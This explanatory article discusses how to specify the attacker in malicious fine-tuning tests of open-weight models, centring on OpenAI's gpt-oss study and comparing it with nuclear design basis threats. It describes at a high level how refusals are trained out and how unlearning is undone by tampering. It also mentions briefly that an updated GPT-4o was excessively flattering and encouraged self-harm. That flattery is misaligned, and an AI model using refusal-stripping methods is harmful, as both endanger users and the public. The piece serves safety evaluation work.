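# Specifying the adversary when testing whether open weights can be fine-tuned into danger

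## What is a malicious fine-tuning test, and why must it name an attacker?

In a malicious fine-tuning test, an AI developer takes the role of an attacker before publishing a model. Its staff train the finished model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests or gets better at dangerous work, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into networks, and then measure how capable the altered model is. The name comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes such a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

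Malicious fine-tuning tests exist because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves.

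Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, which occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, and it takes far less computing. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a scoring rule rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Refusal training uses these methods to make the model decline certain requests, such as for help with a weapon. Because the model learns to refuse through fine-tuning, further fine-tuning can remove that behaviour.

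Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, software that gives them a memory, tools such as a web browser, and the chance to try again after a failure. Elicitation means using training, tools or prompting to bring out the most a model can do.

### What the released model conceals

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues identify "one key flaw" in this method, which is that it tests the released model, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. According to Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, the safety testing Meta reported for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not involve modifying the models.

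Testing a model with prompts alone can give a very different result from testing it with attacks that alter the model itself. Che and colleagues took a small Llama model and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing earns about 0.25, the original model scored 0.70. The most successful method lowered the score to 0.26. Five kinds of adversarial prompt raised it only to 0.28, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Attacks that altered the model itself brought the score back to 0.66. Only one of the eight methods held up at all well against these attacks, at 0.36, and it left a model that produced text that was often not fluent.

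Filters are no more reliable for open weights. A company serving a closed model can screen its inputs and outputs, but anyone running open weights on their own machine can leave the filter off.

A developer who finds out about all this after release can do very little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model was excessively flattering and would encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but motivated people will have kept their own or will find one elsewhere. The developer can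 also release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describe how the model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider circle, and was published in full only after the safety evaluations were complete. This gives more time for testing, but the test still has to be right on the day the weights are released. Even so, as of March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

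### Removing refusals and adding capability

Malicious fine-tuning covers two activities that differ a great deal in difficulty.

Removing refusals from a model takes little data or time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed the protections that developers had built in to resist misuse. The UK AI Security Institute says it takes minutes. Many attackers don't even need to do it themselves, because other people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards trained out. A sensible tester therefore assumes that every attacker, however poor or unskilled, has a version of the model that never refuses.

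Adding capability is harder. To make the model do things it could not previously do well, the attacker needs training material in the dangerous field, people who can judge whether an answer is correct, and enough computing power for a serious training run. Some of the gain may come without malicious intent, because, as Wallace and colleagues note, training for general science or defensive security work can raise the same skills. Some of it requires no training. Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which a model whose developers had filtered biological-threat material out of its training data could still answer questions on the subject when given a relevant textbook or paper.

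An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a model's capability as the upper limit on the help it could give, and its guardrails as the limit on how much of that help it will give. This description fits an attacker who only removes refusals well, but an attacker who trains the model for capability also raises the upper limit.

A single before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of teaching new skills. A released model that refuses every question on a test scores zero, so its score may rise after fine-tuning even if it has learned nothing new. Separating the two effects takes three measurements: the model as released, the model with refusals removed, and the model after training in the dangerous field. The attacker's money, skill, data and time matter most for the gap between the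 last two.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the attacker

What a test of dangerous capability should measure depends on the assumed attacker. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. Once the official settles on insiders, people already employed at the plant, the test can omit skills such as scouting the target from outside, which insiders don't need help with. They may lack the ability to move from one machine to another inside the network undetected, so the test should measure that. In malicious fine-tuning, the choice of attacker also determines which altered model the testers have to build before they can measure anything.

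A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let A be the attacker specification, a written statement of the money, skill, data, tools, organisation and time that the attacker has. Let P(A) be the set of all procedures open to such an attacker, and let s(p) be the score the model reaches on some test of dangerous capability after procedure p. Then

U(A) = the highest value of s(p) for any p in P(A).

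A developer would like to know this number, but nobody can compute it because nobody can list every procedure. The laboratory has only L, the best score from the few procedures it ran.

If the attacker could also have run the laboratory's best procedure, then L ≤ U(A), so L is a lower bound on how well the attacker can do. Only random error in the scores could make this wrong.

L is an upper bound, meaning U(A) ≤ L, only if no procedure in P(A) can score higher than L. This is an assumption about the laboratory's superiority in computing power, methods, data, tools and time, and no experiment establishes it. Greater resources alone do not guarantee the bound. If the laboratory can do everything the attacker can and more, then U(A) ≤ U(laboratory), the best score the laboratory could ever reach. But L may be lower than U(laboratory), so it may also be lower than U(A). For example, a laboratory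 that tries only two recipes in two weeks may score lower than an attacker with fewer resources who finds a better recipe.

Che and colleagues borrow a principle from safety engineering, that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as severs as those they will meet. Engineers, for example, design buildings to bear several times their intended load. For a laboratory, this would mean using better methods than the specified attacker's, in the hope that L overshoots. Their results mostly support the idea. For all eight unlearning methods, the best attack that altered the model beat the best attack that used only prompts. For the original Llama model, though, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best attack that altered the model reached 0.71. The difference is small and may be noise, but the assumption of superiority rules out such a reversal.

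Sources differ on whether simulated tampering gives an upper or a lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights. Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds". On the definitions above, it gives a tighter lower bound, because each stronger attack raises L towards U(A) from below. The result is an upper bound only if one also claims that no attacker will do better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of the worst case.

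A test has to specify the attacker, A, because its result depends on what A can do. An attacker with no limits could train a new and more dangerous model from scratch, so every release would fail and the tester would learn nothing about these particular weights. (Wallace and colleagues explicitly exclude such an attacker.) If the attacker can change nothing, the test covers only the model as released. Every informative test assumes an attacker between these two extremes.

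### A worked example

The following scores are invented. Suppose a model must score below 60 on a 100-point test of dangerous biology, and assume for now that only these procedures exist.

| Procedure | What it takes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model as released | Nothing | 4 |
| Remove refusals | $500 and public data | 38 |
| Also train on public biology datasets | $20,000 and one engineer | 51 |
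| Also run reinforcement learning on expert-written problems, with web search | $2 million and a specialist team | 67 |

Attacker A is a small group with $25,000, one competent engineer and public data. Attacker B has $3 million and can hire specialists. The same weights pass the test with attacker A, where U(A) = 51, but fail with attacker B, where U(B) = 67.

Suppose a laboratory ran the first three procedures and announced that, after malicious fine-tuning, its model scored 51 and stayed under the threshold. The announcement would be true, but the score is exact for attacker A and 16 points too low for attacker B. A reader who doesn't know which attacker the laboratory had in mind can't tell whether the result is reassuring or the testing was incomplete.

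Suppose the laboratory also overlooked a cheap scaffold that raises the score in the third row to 56. Attacker A can afford it, so 51 was only a lower bound for A as well. The verdict still holds because the margin was nine points. If the scaffold had added twelve points, the verdict would have been wrong, and nothing in the laboratory's data would have shown it.

Naming the strongest attacker one can think of can also mislead. A laboratory that worries only about groups like A, but tests with the $2 million procedure, will measure 67 and may withhold a model that A could not have made dangerous.

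### The attacker's options grow

All of this applies to a single date. After release, the weights and the laboratory's score stay the same, but the set P(A) expands. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now get much of their improvement from training applied after pre-training and from extra computation when the model is in use, and anyone who holds the weights can use both. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has become very cheap. The report cites a DeepSeek model fine-tuned this way for roughly $10,000, and other work that needed as few as 1,000 examples. An attacker can also distil from models that did not exist when the laboratory ran its test.

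In the invented example, U(A) would rise from 51 to 67 if somebody published the expert-written problems and the cost of the training run fell below $25,000, even though attacker A would have the same money and the same engineer. If the stronger attacker, B, published the finished model, A could match B's score sooner by downloading it for free.

Developers of closed models face the same drift, but because they run the models on their own servers, they can retest and then restrict them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to keep a "safety buffer" below its danger thresholds and to test more often, or adjust its alert levels, if progress reduces the buffer. The reviewers gave that framework only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements in training. Retesting may still be worth doing with open weights, but the developer can't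 restrict them after release, so the initial buffer has to be wide enough to last as long as the model remains useful to an attacker.

Nuclear regulators addressed the problem of the unlimited attacker earlier with the design basis threat, a written description of the attacker that a site must by law be able to defend against. It gives the site a definite standard to pass or fail, and the test does not cover attackers stronger than the one described.

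## How did OpenAI define and simulate the attacker for gpt-oss?

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI specify the attacker for gpt-oss in a single paragraph. They assume an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and "strong RL infrastructure", meaning the hardware and software for reinforcement learning. The attacker can collect training data in the harmful field and has a large computing budget, such as "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a finished one.

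Eric Wallace, one of the two lead authors, announced the study on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the weights. In a post that Infosecurity Magazine quoted, he called it a "first of its kind safety analysis". Wallace and colleagues later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Open-weight models have since improved so much that the scores are out of date, but the study was the first detailed public account of how a developer had built and run such a test.

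### The attacker on paper

OpenAI's paragraph covers the attacker's money, skill, data and tools, but not the size of the attacker's team, how long the team works or how many attempts it makes.

The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two gpt-oss models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. The imagined attacker could perhaps pay for a run that large. The assumption that this attacker couldn't make such a model must therefore rest mostly on their lacking the expertise, the data and the experiments that a developer pays for before the final run.

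Wallace and colleagues call the attacker "realistic", but they also say they used OpenAI's best internal methods to estimate what "the most sophisticated actors" could do, and these could be very different attackers. In practice, they simulated an attack by OpenAI itself. The team used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, along with private datasets and help from o3, one of the company's closed models. An outsider with $5 million would have had none of the private material. However, the paper doesn't report how much computing power OpenAI's own runs used, so a reader can't tell whether the company spent as much as the $5 million it allowed the attacker.

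The person who alters the model may also not be the person who uses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Novices could not have run OpenAI's fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even building some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and they argue that this helps them estimate an "upper bound" on the help a novice could get. This implies a scenario in which a skilled team alters the weights and an unskilled person uses them. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations, so the same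 people could both alter the model and use it.

The framework also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for it because it judged that gpt-oss was far from High capability and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. As protection, OpenAI had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the pre-training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. After pre-training, it had also trained the model to refuse unsafe requests.

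To undo the model's refusals, OpenAI added a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. After minor adjustments to the training settings, the model refused almost nothing and still did as well on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most attackers could use a simpler method, because it takes few examples to strip refusals from an open model. But this method helps testers because it leaves the model's other abilities intact, so a low score afterwards reflects a lack of ability and not damage from the training.

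OpenAI reported scores for the released model, this anti-refusal version, and the fully trained version. Comparing the three distinguishes greater compliance from new skill.

### Training for biology

For the biology run, the team continued reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. OpenAI focused on browsing because it had earlier found that web access substantially raised scores on biological risk tests.

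The training data included public material, such as question sets on hazardous biology and chemistry, and internal material, such as a set on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI had built that set with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The team also used the browsing data behind Deep Research, OpenAI's web research product. Because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

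Four tests measured the result. The expert baselines below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two baselines, one point above o3 |
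| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both baselines and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol that an expert has used | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote out unpublished protocols they had carried out themselves, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. Because the protocols aren't online, a model with a browser can't look up the answers. The final set has 52 protocols, and 12 experts provided the baseline.

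In their paper, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge, while OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the highest scorer. The card covers the final release and the paper covers a slightly earlier version, which may explain a gap this small. The paper also describes the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the card calls it a consensus of experts.

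SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attacks on the model. According to OpenAI's summary of this wider assessment, the fine-tuned model was below o3 in reliability and depth.

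Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so much of the gain that took it past the experts came from ability it already had. On protocol debugging, where refusals weren't the obstacle, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

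There are at least two possible explanations for this. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before release, so further training of the same kind may have had little to add. Or the team may not have had enough good data, which is hard to collect and needs experts to curate it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the answer affects how the attacker should be specified. If the first is right, a richer attacker using the same method would also gain little, but if the second is right, an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory and experts willing to take their time might do much better.

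The team also made two smaller checks. In the first, they had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most popular answer, which didn't help. In the second, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After the same anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that further pre-training on biology texts might therefore not help an attacker quickly, but they didn't try it. Casper and colleagues point out that other researchers have used filtering to reduce biological knowledge significantly, and conclude that its success may depend on the details of how a developer does it. If so, the comparison is better evidence about OpenAI's filter than about what an attacker could gain by training the model on the missing texts.

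### Training for cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity run, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, college and uncategorised sets. In these puzzles, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or decodes something, to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

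The model worked in an isolated terminal with standard hacking tools installed, and it could browse the web. Solutions to public challenges are easy to find online, so the team used o3 to list sites that carried them, then blocked those sites. The team also blocked any page containing the flag and most pages containing the name of the challenge.

The training achieved very little. On the professional challenges, the model's pass@12 score (the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts) rose slightly, within the margin of error, and finished three percentage points below o3's.

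The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine several steps, such as finding a weak web server, stealing credentials from it and using them to reach another machine. OpenAI rated four of the five as easy. It ran 30 trials of each, and every model, including o3, scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded when given a rough plan. But OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

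Removing refusals and browsing the web, which had improved results in biology, offered little in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, ignoring hints and giving up on promising approaches too early.

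Wallace and colleagues infer that the model lacked general skill at long tasks, which training on hacking puzzles wouldn't fix. This fits the failures they list but is hard to establish. The UK AI Security Institute, writing about its own simulated networks, warns that a model's trajectory alone doesn't show whether it got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If general skill was the obstacle, an attacker could get around it with a better scaffold, or wait for better open models.

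The team tried three other ways to raise the score: training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, having it propose several next steps at each stage and pick the best, and letting it keep trying. The first two each added at most four points.

To estimate how far more attempts would go, they fitted a curve to the scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the estimated chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts would be fully independent if α were 1, but with an α of 0.5, a hundred attempts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones, because the square root of 100 is 10. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

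This is a rough estimate, and Wallace and colleagues call their method naive. The formula assumes that the score reaches 100% with enough attempts. If gpt-oss could never solve some of the challenges, the true number would be higher than 367, and a score of 75% might be impossible.

Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the attacker. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of open-source software can make that many unnoticed, but on a live network, each failure risks detection. Wallace and colleagues draw this distinction, but they don't specify how persistent their attacker is. The same model could be fairly useful to a patient attacker working offline and nearly useless to one who gets a single try.

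### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The main argument was a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3 on almost everything, so it should be below High too.

In cybersecurity this left some room for error, since OpenAI considered o3 to be well short of the High threshold. There was less room in biology, where o3 was close to High, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that reviewed OpenAI's method. METR also said o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA. By the time of the study, OpenAI was also treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry. The biology assessment therefore depended heavily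 on how well the fine-tuned model could find errors in laboratory protocols, which is what ProtocolQA tests.

OpenAI's second argument was about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The maliciously fine-tuned version scored about the same as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences between it and Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking were within the noise. gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other models only on TroubleshootingBench, where the version without malicious fine-tuning also scored higher than they did.

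OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, because it lacked the capacity, and it gave most of them no browser. To get some idea of what browsing might add, the team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. The comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, so correcting the bias would strengthen the claim that gpt-oss added little. However, the scores do not reliably show which open model would be most dangerous in an attacker's hands.

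A marginal comparison also misses risk that builds up over many releases, however good the testing is. If ten releases each raise the best available score by three points, the total rise is thirty points, though each release looks harmless next to the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

OpenAI also acknowledges the limits of its simulation. The training data was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were simple, though other researchers had improved scores with more elaborate ones that split a job among several copies of a model. The team did no additional pre-training, so they didn't test what would happen if an attacker trained the model on the biology texts that had been filtered out. All three shortcomings could have led the team to underestimate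 the danger. On some tests, margins of error several points wide make small differences between models hard to interpret. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so they measure some of the skills an attack would need but don't show whether it would succeed.

OpenAI's model card is inconsistent about what its results show. The biology section refers to conditions designed to test the model's "upper-bound capabilities", while the cybersecurity section describes the results as probable "lower bounds". The second description fits the limitations better.

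### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and preliminary results from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method. OpenAI then used their comments when running the gpt-oss experiments, so the reviewers could influence the design but were not auditing finished results.

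METR could recommend better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, only if they bore on catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That limit rules out some of what a real attacker might do. For example, a group with six months could commission a dataset from specialists, but METR could recommend this only if the work fitted into about three weeks. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

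METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. One of these asked OpenAI to fine-tune on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors. Another asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of that test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

In a third urgent recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the computing power, expertise and data of "low-resource actors". METR counts the recommendation as implemented because the published paper describes the attacker. But that attacker has a seven-figure budget, and the paper gives no separate figures for attackers with less money. OpenAI says it clarified the wording and left cost estimates for later. Readers still can't tell from the paper how much of the fine-tuned model's performance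 someone with $20,000 could have reproduced.

In the last of the six, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and it regards this request as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before running the tests. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release, although they can see what the simulated attacker achieved.

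According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows eight: five of the seven on bringing out capabilities, two of the six on additional tests and one of the three requests for information, but not the one on mitigations. The ninth may be the partly addressed item on criteria, which is missing from the table. Across all reviewers, OpenAI lists 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

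One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI turned down was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to every test. With this scaffolding, a model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected little from doing more. It may have been right, since its experiments showed only small gains. Still, the method takes an attacker few resources, and a full set of runs would have measured how much it helped.

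METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the process did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it made one material cut, removing a comparison of how the published paper and an earlier draft treated the thresholds. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential.

METR adds in a footnote that nobody asked it to consider an attacker with more resources than the one OpenAI had defined. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining, perhaps for ordinary reasons, and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's specification excludes this case, although an attacker with little money could then download the stronger model for free, as attacker A could in the invented example.

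### Tests by other developers

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no such test besides OpenAI's, but their survey doesn't cover anything released since.

SaferAI, an outside safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, a later Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, and Z.ai had published no safety framework for it.

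The released model doesn't refuse those tasks, so removing refusals, the first step of malicious fine-tuning, would not change its score. The score also doesn't show how much further training in biology or hacking would add. By contrast, SaferAI couldn't complete the cybersecurity benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. OpenAI had avoided this problem in its biology comparison by using a version of o3 without refusals, which only the developer of a closed model can readily supply.

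OpenAI later relied on the same worst-case study when it released the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. In its technical report on them, OpenAI explains that it considered the study to apply because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable as far as the weights are concerned, since an attacker who wanted a dangerous model could as easily start from the original gpt-oss. But reusing the study also means assuming an attacker with only the scaffolds, datasets and training methods available in August 2025.

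## What is a design basis threat, and how are sites tested against it?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the design basis threat (DBT) for commercial nuclear power plants and for two factories that handle highly enriched uranium. Owners plan their barriers, cameras and guard posts around the DBT, and the NRC tests those defenses with mock attacks.

The NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s, and its analysts review the threat twice a year. OpenAI specified its attacker in one paragraph, for a single study. The NRC has had to decide several things that paragraph leaves open, including how many attackers there are and who deals with those too strong for the site to stop.

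Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff compared drafts of the protected standard with the final version, interviewed three of the commissioners who had voted on it, and watched three rounds of mock attacks at two sites.

### What the regulation lists

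The DBT has a public version, which NRC regulations have included since 1979. The eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current text. For sabotage that could release radioactive material, it lists these adversary characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the site must assume |
|---|---|
| Organisation | One group or several, possibly with lone individuals, entering at one point or many, by force, stealth or deception |
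| Skill and motive | Military training, willingness "to kill or be killed", and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Inside help | Someone who passes on information, or who opens doors, disables alarms or joins the fighting |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, accurate at long range |
| Equipment | Whatever attackers can carry by hand, including explosives and incapacitating agents |
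| Transport | Land vehicles and boats |
| Vehicle bombs | On land or water, alone or together with an assault |
| Internal threat | A danger from inside the site, which the regulation lists separately from help to outsiders |
| Cyber attack | No further detail |

The list contains no numbers. A more detailed version specifies the number of attackers, the exact weapons, the size of the bombs and the weight each attacker can carry. Site owners receive this version, but the NRC withholds it from the public as "safeguards information" because it could help someone plan an attack.

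The same regulation contains another DBT, for the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. According to GAO, the NRC sets a stricter standard for sites that hold such material than for power plants. Yet the two public lists are worded almost identically, so nearly all of the difference must be in the protected details. Readers of the public text alone can see what kinds of attack a plant prepares for, but not whether its preparations are adequate. GAO found that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to answer public doubts about the standard.

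The public list also omits the attackers' budget and how long they have spent preparing. It describes attackers who are already trained and armed, which suits a guard force because it can act only once an attack begins. In malicious fine-tuning, the tester has to simulate the preparation itself, so a specification copied from the DBT would lack two of the items that matter most.

### Attackers the site does not have to stop

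Someone could mount a larger attack than the DBT describes. The NRC sets the DBT at the level it believes plants must withstand to give the public adequate protection, taking into account who defends them. The guards at a power plant work for the owner or a contractor, and the law doesn't allow them all the offensive tactics open to soldiers. The commissioners therefore agreed that a site must stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but need not "defeat" them.

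Under an older rule from 1967, section 50.13 of the same regulations, a reactor's owner need not design it to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). NRC officials told GAO that the rule's purpose was to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

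The phrase "or other person" could cover a terrorist group, but the NRC has not used the rule to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The commissioners have instead asked whether particular weapons or tactics are typical of an enemy of the United States. GAO found that they had never agreed on a definition.

The federal government, working with state and local police, is mainly responsible for defending against attackers stronger than the DBT. The DBT doesn't include attacks from the air, for example. The NRC works with the Federal Aviation Administration on that danger, and plants must have measures ready to limit the damage if an aircraft hits them. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security "outside the fence", which plant owners don't control. The mock attacks don't directly test how the police or other agencies would respond, so it is uncertain whether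 outside help would be enough. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to withstand a real attack depends on how closely the attack resembles the DBT.

Excluding a strong attacker from a fine-tuning test of open weights may leave a larger gap than excluding the same kind of attacker from a power plant's design basis threat, because governments can't guard a file that people all over the world have copied. They can still watch laboratories, suppliers of dangerous materials and computer networks.

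### From intelligence reports to a number

The NRC relies entirely on other agencies for intelligence. Its analysts search those agencies' reports and secure databases for mentions of nuclear plants and for anything terrorists have learned to do elsewhere. In 1999 they began developing criteria for deciding which capabilities belong in the DBT, to make their recommendations more consistent.

The analysts start by setting aside capabilities that are already in the DBT and those that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. They then ask several questions about each remaining capability:

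- **Who has shown it?** The analysts distinguish groups that operate across borders or inside the United States from groups that operate only in other countries.
- **Where?** A capability seen in North America or another stable region is different from one seen in a civil war. The NRC expects attackers in the United States to have more trouble keeping their plans secret and moving supplies.
- **How often, and how easily can others get it?** The analysts check whether it is for sale on the open or black market.
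- **Against what, how and why?** A target with security like a nuclear plant's tells them more than a poorly guarded one, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002.

The answers can conflict. For example, a weapon might be common, cheap and effective against guarded buildings but never have appeared outside a war zone. GAO describes no formula for weighing the answers, and it stresses that the work involves a lot of judgement. The analysts may ask the intelligence agencies for more information before making a recommendation. Their office reviews the recommendation, and the commissioners decide by majority vote.

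To set the number of attackers in the DBT adopted in 2003, the analysts looked at the size of groups in earlier terrorist attacks around the world. They chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a higher number because a larger group would be more likely to be caught before it could attack. They also concluded that several cells, like those of 11 September 2001, would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

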